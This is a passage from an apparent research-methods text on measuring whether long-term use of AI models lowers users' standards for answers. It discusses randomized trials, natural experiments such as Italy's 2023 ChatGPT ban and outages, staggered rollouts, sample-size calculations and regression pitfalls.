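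A user who doesn't object may still have rejected the answer, and later messages sometimes show this. If an assistant gets a total wrong, a user who later pastes in a version with the right total has noticed and fixed the error, while one who asks for a summary based on the wrong total has accepted it. In coding, researchers can check whether the faulty lines remain in the saved project. If the log doesn't show what users did with the answer, researchers could ask a small random sample of them soon afterward.

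Even then, the log can't show whether someone who used a wrong total missed the error or noticed it and didn't care. Finding out requires asking them directly, as in the test with planted errors. As in a panel, comparing long-time users with newcomers who meet similar errors in month 12 would help separate the effect of experience from that of the date, although the two groups may have differed from the start.

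## Randomized trials of long-term assistant use

People choose when to start using an assistant and how much to use it, so long-time users may have differed from newcomers even before they used one. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups at random, which gives each group a similar mix of easygoing people, early adopters and people with tight deadlines. The groups also match on average in unrecorded traits. If they later judge the same answers differently, the likely cause is what the researchers gave them to use.

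A trial can also separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date, which a panel can't. Researchers could give a random half of the participants access in January and the other half in July, then test everyone in the first week of July. Both groups would have lived through the same news and model launches, and their start dates wouldn't depend on how keen they were to begin. Any difference beyond chance would come from the six months of use.

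A trial only measures the effect of what the researchers randomize. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people became more inclined to take the chatbot's advice with each session, whichever version they used. The researchers randomly assigned the version, but everyone had five sessions. Measuring the effect of repeated use would have required another group that used the chatbot less.

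### Which groups to compare

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would otherwise be doing. In one experiment Tappin describes, talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts didn't reduce it. GPT-3 therefore looks helpful only when compared with the last two activities.

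A study of drift could randomize any of these comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant against none | The overall effect of having an assistant | Few people have never used one, and the group without one may use AI anyway |
| A better assistant against a worse one | Whether standards follow the quality people are used to | People with the worse one may quit or switch |
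| An agreeable assistant against a challenging one | Whether agreement makes people less critical | The two may also differ in accuracy |

The first comparison, between people with and without an assistant, is the broadest and the hardest to interpret. People with an assistant read hundreds of fluent answers, save time, and get less practice at doing the work themselves. If they accept more flawed answers than people without one, the trial won't show which of these changes was responsible.

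Chen and colleagues proposed comparing a better assistant with a worse one, which keeps the amount of use similar between groups. Adaptation-level theory predicts that people used to better answers will demand more. But they also have less reason to check answers, so they may scrutinize them less. These effects could cancel out in a count of accepted answers, so the trial should measure users' standards and their scrutiny separately.

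The third comparison also needs a neutral version. If people with an agreeable assistant accept more than people with a challenging one, agreement may have made the first group more lenient, or criticism may have made the second group stricter. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI for this reason in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They built all three versions on GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and format.

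### The shortage of people without AI

A trial that compares using an assistant with not using one should ideally start with people who have never used one, since existing users' standards may already have changed. Such people are becoming scarce, and those who remain may be avoiding AI on purpose, so their results might not apply to anyone else.

The alternative is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also met people in person more often. The trial didn't measure users' skill, effort or standards for answers, but it found no significant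 difference in time spent working.

A similar trial could test whether people's standards recover after a break from AI, but it couldn't show how those standards had formed. If two weeks without AI didn't change what people accept, AI use may never have changed their standards, or two weeks may have been too short to undo the change.

People who agree to give up AI are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 1,250 met their criteria, which included accepting $40 a week to go without. The AI evaluation group METR had a more serious version of this problem when it asked software developers to do a random half of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part, and that 30–50% of those surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them unaided. One participant finished none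 of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

METR concluded that it was missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so its results probably understate how much AI speeds up work. A drift trial would have a similar problem, because the people who refuse to work without an assistant for two weeks may be the ones whose habits have changed most. Giving everyone an assistant and varying its quality avoids asking anyone to go without one, though the worse version still has to be good enough that people keep using it.

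### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Participants don't always follow their assignments. Among those who finished the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. The researchers could see ChatGPT messages from any device, but they relied on participants' own reports for use of other assistants on phones.

Some trial designs allow participants to use AI outside the study. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) asked 89 people to talk to an assigned assistant about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. The other 60 people carried on using the internet and AI as usual. The study can therefore show the effects of extra emotional use, but not the effects of using AI compared with not using it.

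Outside use makes the groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. Suppose that six months with an assistant raises the chance of accepting a flawed answer from 20% to 25%. If 80% of the access group use the assistant, and 20% of the no-access group find one anyway, the groups will accept 24% and 21%. The *effect of assignment* is then 3 points. To recover the *effect of use*, researchers divide by the difference in use:

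effect of use = effect of assignment / difference in the share who used it = 3/0.6 = 5 points.

This assumes that assignment affects people's judgments only through use, and that nobody would use an assistant if assigned to the control group but not if assigned to the assistant group. The result applies only to people whose use depended on their assignment, not to those who would have used an assistant in either group.

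The formula also treats use as all or nothing. Zhao and colleagues counted someone as non-compliant after a single detected message, even if they did not use AI for the rest of the two weeks. Treating such people as full users would make the difference in use look too small and the effect of use too large.

Researchers should analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who broke the rules, and report the effect of assignment first. People who manage two weeks without AI may be more disciplined or less busy than those who don't, so if researchers dropped the rule-breakers, they would no longer be comparing random groups.

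Dropout is a related problem. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may explain the gap. The results were similar after a statistical adjustment for dropout.

### Outcomes that show a change in standards

Satisfaction is a poor outcome measure for these trials because the groups judge different answers. Suppose one group's assistant gives answers that are half a standard deviation better on average, and everyone's threshold for accepting an answer adapts fully to the quality they get. After a few months, both groups accept 50% of their own assistant's answers, so their satisfaction is the same even though their standards differ. If both groups judged the same answers from the worse assistant, the group used to that assistant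 would accept 50% and the other group only 31%.

The groups may not be rating the same thing. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, people with an assigned assistant rated that assistant, while the comparison group rated AI in general. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a follow-up of the same people a year later, notes that during the original five weeks, satisfaction rose among those with an assigned assistant. That rise could easily have come from people getting to know one product, without any change in their standards.

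A better outcome measure is how often people accept saved answers with known flaws, shown to every group without saying where they came from. The test should also include sound answers. Suppose people accept 20% of flawed answers and 75% of sound ones. In the threshold model, lowering the threshold enough to raise acceptance of flawed answers to 25% would also raise acceptance of sound answers to 80%. If people had only stopped noticing flaws, acceptance of sound answers would stay at 75%.

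Akbulut and colleagues came close to running this test with their household-object task. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted an average of 0.12 more impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no personal information (95% interval about −0.27 to 0.51). They also accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests. If it holds up, memory made people more likely to accept plausible suggestions without clearly making them worse at rejecting impossible ones.

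Participants in that test believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible suggestions, which probably made them more careful than usual. A trial could offer a bonus to a random half of each group. If long-term users miss more flaws only when there is no bonus, they can still find the flaws but have stopped looking closely.

Counting how many planted errors people notice measures scrutiny more directly, as long as researchers ask about errors last. If researchers told people to search for errors, the count would measure something closer to skill.

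Researchers can also measure what people will give up for a better answer. For example, each participant gets a mediocre answer and $2, and names the most they would pay for an expert to improve it. A computer then draws a random price, and the participant buys the improvement at that price if it is no higher than their offer. Because the offer affects whether they buy but not the price, participants have no reason to misstate the most they would pay. Lower offers could mean lower standards, but people used to a weak assistant may also doubt that the improvement will be worth much, so everyone should first see a sample of the expert's improvements.

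The same idea works with time. Participants see answers to one request, one after another, and decide when to stop. If the quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a person with threshold *r* will look at an average of

1/(1 − Φ(*r*))

answers. That is 2 answers when *r* is 0 and 1.4 when *r* is −0.5, so people whose standards have fallen should stop sooner.

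They might also stop sooner because their time has become more valuable. A person who weighs costs against benefits stops when the expected improvement from one more answer no longer covers the cost *c* of reading it. Their threshold then satisfies

*c* = φ(*r*) − *r*(1 − Φ(*r*)),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. A threshold of 0 is right when reading another answer costs the equivalent of 0.40 standard deviations of quality, and a threshold of −0.5 is right when it costs 0.70. Random groups should value their time similarly at the start, but months with a fast assistant may make waiting feel more expensive. Varying the delay between answers would show how much of the difference is due to impatience.

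### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of a flawed answer from 20% to 25%, using the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges one answer, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875)/0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table shows how the number changes under other conditions.

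| Conditions | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| One judgment each | about 1,090 |
| One judgment each, and a quarter of people drop out | about 1,450 |
| One judgment each, with 80% use in one group and 20% in the other | about 3,040 |
| Ten judgments each | about 305 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, because someone who accepts one flawed answer is more likely to accept another. Collecting more judgments from each person is much cheaper than recruiting more people, but with that correlation the trial would still need at least about 220 people per group, however many judgments each person made.

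Ibrahim and colleagues had about 350 people in each group. If each person made one judgment, a trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 29% or more. It could detect the 5-point rise if each person made ten judgments.

### What the nearest trials found

In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, and the researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group without AI only filled in surveys at the start and end.

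People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises people's expectations of human relationships.

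If so, the trial found that people's standards for each other rose, which isn't evidence that they accept worse answers from an assistant. Someone could find their friends less understanding and still reject a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness didn't rise in any group over the three weeks, so they show no sign of growing leniency, but nobody compared them with the quality of the advice.

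Even the claim about human standards is uncertain, because the groups had different conversations with friends and family. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice, and people who followed it may have had worse conversations. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict, but three weeks of advice could have a different effect. Asking every group to rate the same recorded conversation between two friends would test the standard itself.

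In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI help ends. Across three experiments, 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three questions. Participants could skip questions, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

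| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without help: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The solve rate measures skill and the skip rate measures effort. The AI group solved fewer questions in every experiment. It also skipped more, but in the second experiment the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

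The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice questions, but people with AI could solve those without knowing fractions. The exclusions left 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in solve rates was 6 points, down from 17 in the first.

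People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. People chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so this difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fast help changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. Checking an answer is also unaided work, so people could scrutinize answers less if checking starts to feel harder too. The experiments didn't ask anyone to judge an AI's answer, however. They also lasted about 15 minutes, and the final questions came immediately after the help stopped.

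Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran a longer study of skill at MIT, but it had no control group. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with the same chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved accuracy by about 21 points while people were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

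MIT's article on the study, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons), describes this as a decline from before the study started, but the comparison was between two tests that people took just after using the chatbot. On the test at the start of each session, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). The larger decline may partly reflect people getting tired or bored by the end of their third session. Rani and colleagues say that a group doing the same task without AI would help to explain the decline.

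According to a keyword count, participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often, in 28.5% of cases by the last session, up from 20.9% in the first. The researchers had removed in advance the news items that their system misjudged, so the chatbot was nearly always right and it was reasonable to agree with it more. Including items on which it was wrong would have shown whether participants had also become less critical.

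*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a larger four-week trial run by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not users' standards, skill or effort on a task.

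By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that the season or holidays could have caused both changes, since no group went without a chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

The comparisons between voice and text are hard to interpret because the main analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which depended partly on the assigned version. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may be lonelier to begin with than someone who talks to an engaging voice for ten minutes, so comparing people with equal use can bring back differences that randomization had removed. A drift trial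 should first report results without this adjustment.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another month-long experiment with OpenAI that tested whether daily use makes people prefer AI to other people. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose AI over a human next time. But people could go to AI for support more often and still judge its answers as strictly as before.

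### Giving groups with different histories the same test

Online advertisers have dealt with a similar measurement problem for more than a decade. Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, teaches them to ignore ads. The immediate effect of a change, such as more clicks because there are more ads on the page, hides the slower change in users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to separate the two with statistical models, because seasons and other updates kept altering the immediate effect. They changed the experiment instead:

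1. Both groups get the same service for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets the changed service, usually for about three months, while the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups get the same service again.

In the third step, the groups have different histories but see the same thing, so any remaining difference in behavior shows what users learned.

The drawback is that results arrive only at the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Each day, they gave the changed service to a new random sample of people who normally had the old one. These people saw the same ads that day as the group that had used the changed service for weeks, but they had little experience of it. Comparing the two groups every day let the researchers track the learning as it happened. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*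 (2026) credits this as the first experimental design made specifically to infer long-term results from such comparisons.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. Their willingness changed quickly at first and then leveled off. Because of these findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Users who saw poor ads clicked less, which is more like giving up on an assistant than accepting worse answers from it, but the method can measure change in either direction.

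Researchers could give one group a better model and another a worse one for six months, then have both groups judge the same saved answers and use the same model for the same tasks. This shared model should be new to both groups. If everyone switched to the better model, only the group that had used the worse one would notice an improvement, and their delight or confusion could be mistaken for a difference in standards.

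The daily comparison would be harder to copy with assistants. A search page with a few more ads looks much like any other, but someone whose assistant suddenly writes differently in the middle of a project may notice. Their reaction that day would reflect surprise as well as their usual standards. Using saved answers that don't resemble either assistant's style would avoid this problem.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single session. It randomly assigned people doing eight decision tasks to an AI adviser that either declined to give advice on two of the early tasks or gave advice every time. It then examined how readily they accepted advice. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it can show how people respond to an adviser's recent behavior, but not what they get used to over months.

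Attrition can be mistaken for learning in this design too, if demanding users are more likely to quit the worse model. Researchers should therefore test everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped using the assistant.

The leveling-off that Google observed also affects how long a trial should run. Suppose users' standards move halfway to their new level every 30 days. A three-week trial would measure only 38% of the eventual change, and a three-month trial about 88%. If acceptance of flawed answers would eventually rise from 20% to 25%, it would be only about 22% after three weeks, and detecting that smaller rise would take about 7,000 people per group instead of 1,090. Nobody has measured how fast users adapt to assistants, so a first trial should test random parts of each group at different times, such as after one, three and six months.

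Learned differences can also fade once everyone has the same service, as the effect of the earlier weights did in the canister experiment. Researchers should give the shared test right after the groups' separate use ends and repeat it with new answers a few weeks later. If the groups differ on the first test but not the second, people adjusted to their assistant and then adjusted back.

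## Bans, outages and staggered rollouts

A trial that takes an assistant away can only study people who agree to give it up, whereas a government ban or a server failure takes it away from everyone at once, including those who would have refused. When users don't choose the timing of such a change, researchers can compare them with similar people whose access stayed the same, much as they would compare two randomly assigned groups. Economists call this a *natural experiment*.

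### The difference-in-differences calculation

Suppose researchers are surveying an assistant's regular users in two neighboring countries, and one of the countries then blocks the assistant. In each survey, the researchers ask users whether they would use each of several saved answers, all of which contain a serious error.

| Share of flawed answers accepted | Before the ban | Eight weeks into the ban | Change |
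|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 40% | 33% | −7 points |
| Neighboring country | 38% | 37% | −1 point |

The *difference-in-differences* estimate is (33 − 40) − (37 − 38) = −6 points. The change in the first country alone is −7 points, but this includes the effect of anything that changed in both countries, such as news about AI errors. The difference between the countries during the ban is −4 points, which understates the effect because users in the first country were 2 points more lenient to begin with. An effect of −6 points would suggest that using the assistant had made people more willing to accept flawed answers, and that eight weeks without it undid at least part of the change.

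This assumes that without the ban, acceptance would have changed by the same amount in both countries. Nobody can observe that, but several survey rounds before the ban would show whether acceptance had been changing at the same rate in both. If it had already been falling by 3 points more every eight weeks in the first country than in the second, half of the estimated effect would come from a trend that began before the ban.

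A ban also makes news, and a regulator's warning could make even people who kept their access more suspicious of AI. Users of a different assistant in the same country would have heard the same warning without losing access. If they became stricter too, the news would be a more likely cause than the loss of access.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban. The difference then disappeared, and total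 activity did not clearly change at any point.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up such tools.

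Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this analysis with a larger one in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no overall effect on output. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Projects also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. More experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

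The acceptance of proposed changes is the result most relevant to scrutiny, because a project's owner judges the code independently of the person who submitted it. Novices may have been submitting faulty code from ChatGPT without noticing the faults, but Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider that ChatGPT may have distracted them. Even if novices did miss faults, ChatGPT was only four months old, so they may have been just as uncritical when they first used it.

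In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four during it and four after. When Italians lost access, their output fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Reviews, discussions and problem reports rose by 9.6% when access returned. Novices' output benefited most from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it.

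Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to capture work that goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That may explain the disagreement, but a longer window also leaves more time for unrelated events in Italy to affect the results. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the results for novices remain unsettled.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts, and their reports contained fewer signs of AI-written text. ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped them, but forecast accuracy doesn't show how carefully they had checked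 what it wrote.

### How leaks shrink the effect of a ban

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, lists three weaknesses of Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study: the ban was short, some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have used a VPN. Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

Suppose 40% of programmers use an assistant before it is banned, and half of those get around the ban. Only 20% of all programmers lose access, so a 6-point effect on them shows up as 1.2 points in the whole group. If researchers know who used the assistant before the ban, they can compare only those people in both countries, which raises the measured effect to 3 points. As in a randomized trial, the analysis should still include people who got around the ban.

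### Bans since 2023

Later bans have covered workplaces, schools and single models, and some would suit a study of standards better than others. Sweden's Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude on staff work computers in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) reports that staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and that some can reach the blocked assistants through an internal platform. The tax agency and the national board for institutional care have similar blocks.

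Employees of agencies without a block would make a good comparison group. But many affected staff will have switched to another assistant, so a study would need to check whether the replacement was better or worse.

Anthropic tightened its rules for Russia in mid-November 2026, and employees of companies registered there can't use Claude even when abroad. The headline of Charter'97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exaggeration. The figure comes from a technical lead at the company MWS AI, who estimated that up to 90% of *Claude's* Russian users may have run into restrictions. Claude was already officially unavailable in Russia, so these users had found a way around earlier rules and might do so again.

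Masnick (2026) reports another case, in which Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on them. Users who went back from Fable 5 to an older, weaker Claude model could have shown whether people who are used to better answers judge weaker ones more harshly. But Fable 5 had been available for little more than a week, which is probably too short for users' standards to adjust.

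A classroom ban is easier to enforce during exams than at home. Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, in *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, taught two sections of the same economics course, allowing AI in one (29 students) and banning it in the other (28). They detected no effect on supervised exam scores or final grades. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students with access to AI were more engaged in class activities, but neither engagement nor exam scores measure what students would accept from an assistant.

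Some bans don't remove access to AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studies bans on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Under a rule against posting AI-written answers, people can still read such answers in private, so researchers can't use the rule to measure how people judge answers after a period without AI.

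### What outages reveal

Outages are more common than bans. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites the internet-testing company Ookla's counts of days when users reported over ten times the usual number of problems with an AI app. Across four major apps in the United States, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The timing of outages may not be entirely random, because heavy use can overload a service, so researchers should compare outage days with equally busy days that had no outage.

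In finance, researchers have used outages to test whether people rely on AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just published news. Cheng's university, SMU, reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds that had adopted AI returned 3–5 percentage points a year more than other funds, and used outages to test whether ChatGPT explained the difference.

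These results show that investors were using ChatGPT at the time, but not whether they would have accepted its advice as readily a few months earlier. Trading volume would fall during an outage whether investors usually checked every suggestion or none.

An outage of a few hours is also too short for standards to recover. If losing the assistant eventually lowered people's acceptance of flawed answers by 5 points, at the speed assumed earlier for trials (half the remaining change every 30 days), a four-hour outage would lower it by about 0.02 points and a four-week ban by about 2.4 points. If ratings of saved answers changed noticeably during a short outage, annoyance or a different mix of respondents would be a better explanation than recovering standards.

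*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found emotional attachment as well as practical dependence. But people who post about an outage probably mind it more than most users do. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models, starts from the idea that people notice how much they use a technology when it breaks. If so, an interruption could make users more critical for a while, even if their standards had never fallen.

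Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages to study learning. They followed 5,172 customer-support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about software. Some had a GPT-3-based tool that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and a failure might affect only people who logged in after it began or whose work ran on a particular server.

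During outages, workers who normally had the AI tool finished chats about 15–25% faster than they had before they ever used it. The gain was small in the first month of use and larger after three months. It appeared among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers learned from the suggestions. In 15-minute experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, people solved fewer problems after losing AI help.

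The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. Customers may also have asked different questions during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem. Shorter chats could therefore mean that workers had become more skilled or that they had become satisfied with less thorough answers.

### Staggered rollouts

When an organization introduces an assistant in stages, people who don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group for those who do. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, support workers received the tool mainly between late 2020 and early 2021. Each had to attend a training session, and only two trainers were available, so members of the same team started at different times. In an average team, 5% of workers had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

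Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15%, while customer satisfaction stayed about the same. The least skilled workers resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled had no significant increase, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

Managers chose which workers got the tool first. Workers who eventually got it had resolved 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The analysis compares workers with their own earlier results, which removes stable differences in skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated it using the date when the tool first reached each worker's team, because managers could less easily favor individuals in that comparison. The effect on chat length was almost identical.

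This study also comes closest to measuring whether users become easier to satisfy. Workers followed an average of 38% of the tool's suggestions, a share that grew over time. The third who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month started below 20%, and their rate rose by more than half by the fifth month. Some of that rise could be chance, because workers selected for an unusually low month tend to rebound. But the third who started highest stayed just above 50% instead of falling back, and workers of every skill level followed more suggestions over time. The rise also appeared when each worker was compared only with their own average, so workers leaving doesn't explain all of it.

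The most skilled workers increased their use of suggestions as fast as everyone else, although the tool slightly reduced the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been relying on it too much, taking an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. That would be standard-lowering drift, but there are other possible reasons for the rise:

- The suggestions may have improved. This seems unlikely to explain much, because workers who received later versions of the tool gained no more in their first month than earlier ones had.
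- Workers may have started to write like the tool. A reply counted as following a suggestion if the worker typed something very similar, even without copying it.
- Most workers did better by following suggestions, so they had good reason to trust them more.

Auditors could test for drift by checking whether the suggestions these workers accepted got worse between their first and fifth months while the tool's suggestions overall did not.

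Studies of coding assistants have mainly measured output. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cui and colleagues in which developers using GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that productivity gains shrank between writing code and releasing software, which they attribute to the work humans still had to do. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

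*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) is more relevant to scrutiny because it counted reviews as well as code. After Copilot's launch, core contributors to open-source projects submitted less code than before, relative to other contributors, and reviewed more of other people's code. The paper reports a 42.9% drop in submissions, but it uses the formula for an increase. Its coefficient of 0.357 implies a drop of about 30%. Busier reviewers may look at each change less carefully, but a count of reviews can't show whether they did.

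Companies also release features to some countries or customers before others. Change.org offered its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used that gap to study the tool's effects. The tool changed how petitions were written but not how well they did. A petition's success depends on what readers think of it, so this result doesn't show whether writers settled for weaker drafts.

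### Why simple regressions mislead when effects grow

Researchers usually analyze a staggered rollout with a *two-way fixed effects* regression,

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β*A*ᵢₜ + error,

where αᵢ is each person's baseline, δₜ captures changes that affect everyone in month *t*, and *A*ᵢₜ is 1 if person *i* has the assistant that month and 0 if not. If the effect of having it grows over time, β can be badly wrong.

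In a hypothetical example, two teams of equal size judge flawed saved answers. The early team gets an assistant at the start of month 2 and the late team at the start of month 3. Using the assistant raises acceptance by 2 percentage points in the first month of use and by 6 points in the second. Without the assistant, acceptance would have stayed at 20%.

| Share of flawed answers accepted | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
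|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| Late team | 20% | 20% | 22% |

The regression averages two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early team's acceptance rises by 2 points while the late team's stays the same, so the first comparison correctly gives +2. From month 2 to month 3, the late team's acceptance rises by 2 points and the early team's by 4. The regression uses the early team as the comparison group because its access didn't change, which makes the second comparison 2 − 4 = −2. The two average to zero, so the regression estimates no effect even though the assistant made both teams more lenient.

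Econometricians have developed several estimators that avoid using people who already have the treatment as if they were untreated:

- Callaway and Sant'Anna compare each group of starters with people who haven't started yet or never will, then average the results.
- Sun and Abraham estimate a separate effect for each group of starters and each month of use before averaging.
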